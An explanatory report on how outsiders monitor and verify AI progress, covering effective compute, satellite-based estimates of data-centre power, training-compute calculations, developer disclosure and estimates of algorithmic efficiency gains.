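# Monitoring and verifying AI progress when software gains cannot be observed

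## What is there to monitor in AI progress?

AI progress means that AI systems become more capable and cost less to build and run. Developers achieve it in two broad ways, by buying more and faster computer hardware and by improving software (the algorithms, the training data and the low-level code that runs on the chips). Monitoring means gathering evidence about both, with or without the developers' help. Hardware is much easier to monitor because chips have manufacturers and delivery records and sit in buildings with power lines, while a software improvement may be a few lines of code or an idea that an engineer takes to their next employer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) observes that data centres and chips are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint.

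### Training, post-training and inference

Most of the systems discussed here are general-purpose models, which are neural networks that can handle text, images, computer code and much else. Developers train a network by adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers on which its behaviour depends, until its outputs are good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes the first stage of training as pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples of general data. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

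In post-training, the next stage, developers fine-tune the model on narrower, selected examples or apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Inference means running the finished model each time a user asks it something. Some models, known as reasoning systems, write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computing power per answer.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work), but the trained model can run on only a few, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Outsiders can therefore easily notice a large training run but can hardly detect a single running copy of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains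 came largely from bigger models and bigger initial training runs. Progress therefore depends less than it did on the initial training runs, which outsiders can observe most easily.

### Six sources of progress

The unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and a model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. More or faster chips raise that total. Software progress is every gain that does not come from more or better hardware.

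Algorithms are the design of the network and the procedure that trains it. The standard example is the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer. Data improves when developers filter out rubbish, change the mix of subjects, or have other models write new training material. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, argues that better data accounts for most of what people call "algorithmic progress". Measures of algorithmic efficiency conventionally include gains from better data.

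Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. It is a cheap way to reproduce capabilities that someone else has already paid to develop, but it cannot by itself advance the frontier because it needs an existing teacher. Inference methods get better answers from a model without changing its weights, for instance by letting it reason for longer or giving it tools.

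Software progress also includes better kernels and compilers. A kernel is a low-level program that runs on a chip, and a compiler translates a model's operations into kernels and optimises them. Good kernels and compilers raise utilisation, the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that a workload achieves.

These sources of progress are hard to separate in practice. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes computing budgets and algorithmic innovations as tightly coupled, and finds that a precise breakdown of past progress is still largely unknown.

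### Effective compute

Researchers combine hardware and software in one quantity. Algorithmic efficiency, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines it, concerns the compute budget that a given level of performance requires. If a new method reaches the old performance with half the compute, efficiency has doubled relative to the old method. Then:

**effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency**

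*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. Raw training compute grew by a factor of 300,000, and better algorithms contributed a further factor of 25, which the paper describes as conservative. An outsider who counted every FLOP perfectly would therefore have underestimated the growth in effective compute by a factor of 25.

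Now take two developers, A and B, in the same year. Each has 30,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100, and each achieves 40% utilisation, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip. Each trains for 96 days, which is about 8.3 million seconds:

30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 8.3 × 10⁶ s ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

A uses the reference methods, so its efficiency is 1 and its effective compute is 10²⁶ FLOP. B's researchers have found a way to reach any given capability with half the compute, so B's efficiency is 2 and its effective compute is 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To match B, A would have to use twice as many chips or train for 192 days. The buildings, chip deliveries, electricity bills and dates look the same for both. The difference appears only when someone tests the finished models, and even then a better score for B could have other explanations.

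Low-level code changes even the part that outsiders can count. Suppose B's engineers also write better kernels that raise utilisation from 40% to 50%. The same chips then perform 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 96 days, and B's effective compute rises to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The identity is a simplification, and Epoch AI points out its limits. It treats efficiency as a single number, but some innovations help more at large scale than at small, so a factor of 2 measured on a small model may differ on a large one. Distillation also distorts estimates of efficiency, because analysts usually count only the compute that trained the student model and leave out the teacher's, which makes the student look remarkably efficient. And if nobody has yet trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities but does not make possible the higher ones that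 a true doubling of efficiency would. The identity also leaves out inference methods, which can make a model more useful without changing its effective compute.

### Observing, estimating and verifying

To observe something is to see it or its direct trace, such as a data centre in a satellite photograph, a price list, or a model's answer to a test question. To estimate a quantity is to work it out from traces and assumptions when nobody outside has seen it. For example, an outsider who knew A's chips and dates exactly, but only that utilisation was between 30% and 50%, would estimate A's training compute at between 0.75 and 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is good enough for many purposes.

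Verifying is more demanding, since it means checking a specific claim well enough that a party that distrusts the claimant can rely on the result. For example, A might claim to have used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP on any model this year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides such a problem into two parts. The checker must confirm that A has accurately declared how it uses its chips, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Photographs of A's main site can't establish the second point.

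Researchers in the field use "verification" more loosely than this. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines it broadly enough to include what others call reporting and monitoring, and Scher applies it to anything that gives one party justifiably more confidence in another's compliance. The narrow sense is worth keeping because a careful estimate may satisfy a scholar without reassuring a suspicious government.

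### Four observers

The public, which here includes academics, journalists and independent forecasters, has only the papers and models that developers release, company statements and commercial satellite images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how developers make and test most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally.

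A regulator with legal powers can demand records and punish false answers within its jurisdiction, but much of what it receives is still the developer's own account. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, notes self-reporting requirements in the EU, the United States and China, and warns that these do not replace external oversight.

A rival firm cannot force a competitor to disclose anything, but it knows what to look for. It can buy access to the competitor's model, probe it and hire people who worked on it, and its engineers can recognise a technique from a slight hint. Firms know this about each other, and *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the fear of losing core insights to competitors as one reason they disclose so little.

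A state's intelligence services can monitor a rival using satellites, intercepted communications, informants and hackers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* uses the arms-control term "national technical means" for methods that need little or no access granted by the suspected country. These methods work well for tracking large-scale activity, such as investment in computing and power. Harack and colleagues doubt that even successful espionage would give reliable, continuing access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues note that third parties have trouble checking intelligence, so a state may be sure of a violation but unable to convince anyone else.

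The table sets the six sources of progress against these observers.

| Source of progress | Trace it leaves | Who can see the trace | Can anyone verify a claim about it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Buildings, power supply, chip sales | All four observers, in differing detail | Number and location of declared chips, given site access; absence of hidden chips, no |
| Algorithms | Papers, code, experiment records, staff knowledge | Public, if published; regulator, on demand; rival firm, through hiring; rival state, through espionage | Not between rivals |
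| Data | Contracts, web crawling, stored files | Suppliers; regulator, on demand; rival state, through espionage | Barely; methods are at the research stage |
| Distillation | Query logs, resemblance between outputs | Firm that runs the teacher sees the logs; any user can compare outputs | Not reliably |
| Inference methods | Response time, price, test scores | Any customer, once the model is on sale | Scores, by repeating the test; the method behind them, no |
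| Kernels and compilers | Speed, price, internal code | Customers see speed and price; regulator can demand the code | No established method |

The entry for data is open to dispute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the provenance of training data among what parties can verify now or in the near future. Scher examines a published technique for proving that particular data trained a particular model and judges that it needs more research before anyone could implement it. Scher's assessment is more specific. Even a record of where a dataset came from would not establish how much it improved the model, which is the harder half of the problem.

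Hardware's better rating applies only to counting chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras immediately if governments let them in. Verifying what the chips compute is harder. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable if states adopted them today, but verifiable after about five years of serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds that most of the mechanisms best suited to a treaty still need research or remain speculative.

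### Who needs to know, and why

Forecasters who track only chips while software is improving will predict that AI systems reach a given capability later than they actually do, and the error will be larger the faster software improves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends tracking effective compute and the multipliers that software adds to hardware. But it also notes that many of the most informative signs that AI is speeding up its own development, such as how many experiments a laboratory runs and how much of its code AI agents write, are proprietary.

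Regulators need to decide which models to scrutinize before they know what those models can do. They often use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that an international agreement can state its threshold as total work, in FLOP, or as processing speed, in FLOP/s. Total work suits a rule about a training run, and speed suits a rule about a cluster of chips. Both are proxies for capability, and hidden efficiency gains make them less reliable. A threshold of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would apply to neither A nor B, although A could match B's model only by crossing it. Baker and colleagues caution that proving a developer stayed under a limit does not show that the limit addressed the danger.

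Treaty negotiators face the hardest version of the problem because the parties they represent expect to be cheated. States often will not bind themselves unless their counterparts do too. Harack and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from cooperation but neither dares to go first. Reliable checking can change that by making violations likely to be detected and letting honest parties show that they are complying.

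Suppose A and B are states that have both promised to stop at 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors confirm that both kept their word. B still has twice the effective compute. Harack and colleagues include rapid algorithmic progress among the pessimistic assumptions in their designs. Scher argues that a lasting halt to AI development would have to cover algorithms and data as well as chips.

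## How well can outsiders estimate the computing power used for AI?

Outsiders can estimate computing power better than any other input to AI progress, because AI chips come from a few factories and fill large buildings. An analyst with good satellite images and public records can usually estimate a large site's power capacity to within a factor of about 1.4. The compute used for a particular model is much harder to estimate, because developers divide their chips among many jobs and seldom publish the breakdown.

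### The chip supply chain

Several companies design AI chips, chiefly Nvidia, but nearly all of them depend on the same few manufacturers, which *How to Catch a GPU* lists. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips (the processors) and dominates the packaging step that joins them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM. ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. An analyst can therefore estimate how many AI chips exist by tracking these firms' output.

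Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Finding the chips is harder than finding their owners, and Epoch AI identified the buildings housing only 15% of the chips in this count. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a later, higher figure for the coverage of its data centre database, 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. This second figure gives more weight to faster chips, so the two are not directly comparable.

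China is building its own AI chip supply chain, and counts based on TSMC's customers will miss the chips it produces. Its output is small for now. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

Trade and financial records can help show where chips go. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that governments look for imports of fast chips that exceed what a region's declared data centres need, and that banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. Buyers can get around both checks, for instance by using shell companies or locally made chips. A supplier's accounts can also reveal an AI company's plans. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), was then a private company and did not have to publish accounts, but SemiAnalysis' *xAI's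 Colossus 2* worked out its power plans from the accounts of Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a listed company that rents out gas turbines. Solaris had orders for 1,700 megawatts (MW), and xAI accounted for 67%, or about 1,140 MW.

### Estimating a data centre from outside

Epoch's analysts learn of a site from company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases. They then buy satellite images and look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

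The cooling units matter most for the estimate. Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans. The analysts then calculate:

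**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. From these, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

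To convert a site's power into compute, the analysts need to know which chips it holds. If the company has not said, they assume the site holds the chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened. They calculate the number of chips by dividing the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power. They then multiply that number by the chip's peak computing rate and convert the total into H100-equivalents.

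Epoch says that its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. When Epoch had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. This comparison slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch had tuned the model on the same data. Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre can house tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

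Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (updated 6 November 2026) ranks the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is second with 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is third with 824 MW. The order of the top two is uncertain because the gap between them is much smaller than the usual error in such estimates.

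Ranking the sites by compute also changes their order. Epoch AI then puts Colossus 2 first, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents (about 1,180 per megawatt), and New Carlisle third, with 818,000 (about 790 per megawatt). For a Chinese site with Huawei chips, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or about 480 per megawatt. An analyst who knew a site's power exactly but guessed the wrong chips could therefore misjudge its compute by a factor of more than two.

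Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* bases its 946 MW estimate for the site mainly on a stock-market filing by SpaceX. The filing describes three batches of Nvidia processors, which need about 210, 220 and over 400 MW, or at least 830 MW in total for the servers. Epoch's standard allowance of 14% for other computing equipment brings the total to 946 MW. The analysts also made two estimates from the equipment on the site. The cooling units could support about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines about 900 MW. Both figures are slightly below 946 MW but well within the usual error, which makes the company's filing credible.

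Satellite images can also contradict a company's claims. Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that images at the time showed only about 350 MW of cooling. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a similar case in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete. An image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

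The same study gives more caveats about other uses of satellite images. They are good for following construction at a known site, but analysts may fail to recognise a data centre whose location they do not already know, and once a site is running there is little left to see from above. The study reports that Epoch's calculations for Colossus 1, an older site in Memphis, ranged from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

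Electricity records can fill some of these gaps, since a data centre draws a large and nearly constant load. But cryptocurrency mines do too, and *How to Catch a GPU* cites an official count of 137 in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. The local utility may also see nothing unusual if a site makes its own power. According to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, Colossus 2 gets electricity from turbines at a former power plant that xAI bought across the state line in Mississippi.

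### Estimating a single training run

There are two common ways to estimate how much compute went into a model. The first starts from the model itself. In a dense model every parameter (one of the network's adjustable weights) takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word), and then:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Analysts can estimate pre-training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by 6. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token: one multiplication and one addition to process the token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Many recent models use only part of the network for each token, so analysts count only the active parameters. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a Chinese reasoning model, has 37 billion active parameters and was pre-trained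 on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to a commenter's figure of about 3 × 10²⁴ in the forum thread *How to update if pre-training is dead*. This method works well when the developer publishes both the active parameter count and the number of training tokens, which developers of closed models rarely do.

The second method starts from the hardware, as in the earlier example of developers A and B:

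**training compute = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × time**

Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which trains one model for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ s ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

An outsider might get the chip count from satellite images but would have to guess much of the rest. The table shows how the estimate varies if utilisation could be 30% to 50%, the run 60 to 120 days long, and the share of chips used anywhere from half to all.

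| What changes | Low estimate (FLOP) | High estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, 30% or 50% | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Duration, 60 or 120 days | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Share of chips, 50% or 100% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| All three together | 0.8 × 10²⁶ | 5.2 × 10²⁶ |

The highest estimate is nearly seven times the lowest. If the analyst inferred the chip count from the site's power, and that count could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the range widens to between 0.6 × 10²⁶ and 7.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These extremes occur only if every error is in the same direction, so the true figure will usually be nearer the middle.

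Estimates also depend on the number format used in training. An H100's rating of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s applies to 16-bit numbers. Its peak for 8-bit numbers, which Epoch believes most frontier training runs now use, is almost twice as high. Two analysts with the same evidence can therefore produce estimates that differ by almost a factor of two if they assume different formats.

A sevenfold range is narrow enough to distinguish this run from DeepSeek's, which used about a hundredth as much compute. But Epoch estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, so the range covers more than a year of growth. It is also too wide to show whether a developer has stayed just under a legal limit.

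### What the chips were doing

Even a perfect count of a developer's chips would leave most of this uncertainty, because developers use the same hardware to try out ideas, pre-train models, run reinforcement learning, generate training data and answer customers' questions. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or inference. An analyst with satellite images can't tell these activities apart because they look much the same from outside the building, though inspectors with access to the chips might be able to.

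Outsiders may not even know whose model the chips are training. SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 1, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of the site's computing capacity. At Colossus 2, Anthropic and the software company Cursor use chips alongside SpaceXAI. Many other rental agreements are secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without something like a know-your-customer rule, which would require companies that supply compute to identify their clients.

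Chip counts can be misleading, as OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, shows. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it performed better on many useful tasks. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before.

Epoch attributes this to a change in post-training. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train reasoning models in which tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. Because post-training was so small, tripling it cost very little. Epoch estimates that the new techniques allowed a developer to cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its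 example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result with $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks it did not because this would have required more experiments and specially prepared data than OpenAI had time for, with Anthropic ahead in coding and customers waiting for a model called GPT-5. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so an outsider who tracked only chips or spending would have expected a bigger training run.

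This account is inferred from published prices, press reports and benchmark results. Epoch's estimate of a tenfold saving is rough and varies with the benchmark. Epoch also says it is unclear whether a model's total compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training data.

For the closed frontier models of 2026, Epoch's account contains a forecast rather than an estimate. In September 2025, Epoch predicted that OpenAI would use far more compute to train GPT-6 than it had used for GPT-5, and probably more than it had used for GPT-4.5, because developers could not keep expanding post-training so fast without it becoming a large share of total training compute. Data-centre capacity can at best give an upper limit. By the same calculation as before, a developer using all of Colossus 2 for a single 90-day run at 40% utilisation would have used about 3.5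 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Since at least three companies use the site, any real run there was probably considerably smaller.

### What developers disclose

Developers could settle most of these questions by publishing a few numbers, but they have become less willing to do so. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a survey that scores developers out of 100 for openness, found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about, along with training data and what happens to models after release.

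Part of that fall may come from changes to the survey. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several of the 100 indicators stricter and scored companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time. But some companies also became more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model and that Google released the documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers asked about it. In contrast, AI21 Labs rose from second-to-last place in 2023 to first in 2025 among the six companies scored in all three editions.

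### Chips that outsiders miss

All these methods work best on large commercial sites whose owners are not trying to hide them. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that would look odd on an ordinary building. A site a tenth of that size has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or a hotel, and 100 H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single open-source study, in which a computer program found every data centre in its sample above that size and none below it, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

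Better chips will make this harder. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation chips perform per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a site that stays just below 10 MW could hold about four times as much compute in three years as it could today.

Barnett describes several kinds of hardware that are especially hard to track. Smuggled chips may have no sales or customs records. States may keep large numbers of chips in military data centres closed to foreigners, and a state that expects a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Barnett considers newly made chips much easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories produce them.

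Developers can also spread a training run over several places. Baker and colleagues note that such decentralised training is increasingly successful, which makes it less useful to look for one enormous building. Large developers already openly split runs between big clusters. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5 (quoted on the web page *GPT-4.5*). Outsiders can still find sites of that size, but they would have much more trouble detecting a run spread across many small ones.

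The ownership figures give a rough limit on the size of any hidden cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that analysts could probably trace all but about a million of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch did not assign to a particular company, so a hidden cluster is unlikely to be larger than that. The paper adds that nobody can rule out an actively concealed facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

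An international agreement with inspections and supply-chain audits would find more chips than outsiders can today. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which proposes such an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would still escape monitoring, but says that nobody knows the number. If someone could bring all the missing chips together for one 90-day run, then under the assumptions of the worked example, 10,000 would yield about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 500,000 about 1.6 × 10²⁷. The researcher expects the number to shrink as hidden chips wear out, but knows of no good estimate of how long that would take.

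## How fast is algorithmic efficiency improving, and how does anyone know?

The training compute needed to reach a given capability is falling, and published estimates of the rate range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Nobody outside the AI companies can observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers infer it as the part of AI models' improvement that growth in training compute does not explain.

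Suppose that matching this year's best model with last year's methods would take ten times the training compute used for last year's best model. Effective compute has then grown tenfold. If actual training compute only doubled, researchers attribute the remaining factor of 10 ÷ 2 = 5 to better software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this remainder to the Solow residual, economists' measure of technological progress, which is the growth in output that extra workers and machines do not explain.

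The software gain is calculated as a residual, so any error in the inputs carries over into the estimate. If training compute had actually grown fourfold, the software gain would be a factor of 2.5. If instead the improvement had been worth a thirtyfold increase in compute, the software gain would be a factor of 15. Both inputs are uncertain. Outsiders often know a closed model's training compute only to within a factor of several. To estimate what an improvement is worth in compute, they also need to know how capability rises with compute when methods stay the same, and developers rarely keep their methods fixed long enough to show this.

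### Fitting an equation to many models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for language models going back to 2012 and fitted one equation to all of them. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, sets it out in this form, with the symbols slightly simplified here:

**loss = E + A/(pN)ᵅ + B/(qD)ᵝ**

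Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the loss no model can get below. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers fit to the data. The software terms, p and q, measure how well a model uses its parameters and its data. If p doubles, a network performs like an older one with twice as many parameters. The researchers assumed that p and q grow exponentially with the calendar date.

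*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarizes a study of 231 models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.7× a year, which most people round to 3×, with an interval of about 1.8× to 6.3×. Over the whole period, the gain compounds to roughly 22,000×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which cites a 2024 study, probably took the "2-6x per year" it gives policymakers from this interval. That range is now too narrow, because Epoch AI reports that a recalculation with updated data left the central estimate at 3× but widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64×.

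*Algorithmic progress in language models* lists several weaknesses in its own method. The method cannot attribute the gain to particular innovations, and it counts gains from better data as well as from better algorithms. Researchers may also have adopted testing methods over the years that give their models better scores.

Whitfill's objection is more serious. The equation assumes that all developers have the same software quality on a given date, but some have better methods than others, and those methods may influence how much compute a developer uses. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the equation attributes some of software's contribution to compute, and the estimate for software is too low. If developers with poor methods compensate by using more compute, the estimate is too high. In a newsletter post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the lead researcher on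 the 2024 paper, calls the objection potentially devastating and accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than his paper estimated.

A later study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), allowed for differences between developers. It used the scores of 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its regression splits each score into a part due to compute, a part that all developers gained over time, a part specific to the developer and a remainder specific to the model. The shared gain was 7.5× between the first and last periods of the study, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart. That is roughly 3.4× a year, close to the older estimate.

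But the differences between developers were larger than the shared gain. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Part of Microsoft's lead may come from its small Phi models, which were trained on machine-written text, because the compute used to produce that text isn't counted. Mertens and colleagues also found large differences within companies. After adjusting for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. An outsider who measures one model's efficiency therefore learns little about its developer's other models, and even less about the field.

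### Putting all benchmarks on one scale

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) wear out. A benchmark that is hard enough to separate the models of 2025 would have given every model of 2020 a score near zero, while the newer models would all get nearly full marks on the older tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by linking the tests through the models that took more than one of them. They assume that:

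**score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))**

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. Each model has one capability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0. GPT-4's capability is then 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date, uses the same method on a different scale.

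A single capability score cannot fully describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the method predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Still, the scores explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of a separate measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete.

The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. To find software's share, the researchers needed to know how much capability rises with compute alone, so they looked at families of models that Meta had trained in several sizes with the same recipe. Within a family:

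**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

The slope k is the return on compute, and b is the quality of the software. There was enough data to estimate slopes for only three families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each, and the slopes differed. These differences affect the estimate of software progress, as a simplified calculation shows. If capability rises by 0.55 units and training compute grows fivefold each year, effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(0.55/k) a year, and dividing that factor by 5 gives the part due to software.

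| Slope k | Yearly growth in effective compute | Part due to software |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (Llama 2) | 16× | 3× |
| 0.168 (average of the three) | 26× | 5× |
| 0.12 (Llama 3.1) | 98× | 20× |

Ho and colleagues' full calculation gave 4× a year with the Llama 2 slope and 20× with the Llama 3.1 slope. Their central estimate was 6×, with a range from 1× to 50×. They distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. Tracking the models with the best software at each date, instead of the most capable models, raised their central estimate to 9×. Even with perfect figures for capability and compute, whether the answer was 4× or 20× would depend largely on twelve models from one company.

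The scale can also help detect sudden acceleration. In simulations where progress doubled in speed, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. It also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so Ho and colleagues recommend using it only to flag cases for further investigation. On the real data, it found a 1.95-fold acceleration around April 2024, just short of their twofold threshold. Because the method tracks overall capability, a surge in spending on chips could trigger it as easily as a breakthrough in software.

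### Drawing lines through the cheapest models

A simpler method uses no equation for software. The analyst picks a capability level and finds the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line fitted through these models shows how fast the training compute needed to reach that level is falling. This measures catch-up progress, because every model after the first reaches a level that an earlier model had already reached.

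MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Scher, applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025. It uses compute figures from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The rate varied by capability level, with a median of 16× a year, so the compute needed halved every 2.9 months. An average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted more was about 60×, a halving every two months. After considering other evidence, Scher expected about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

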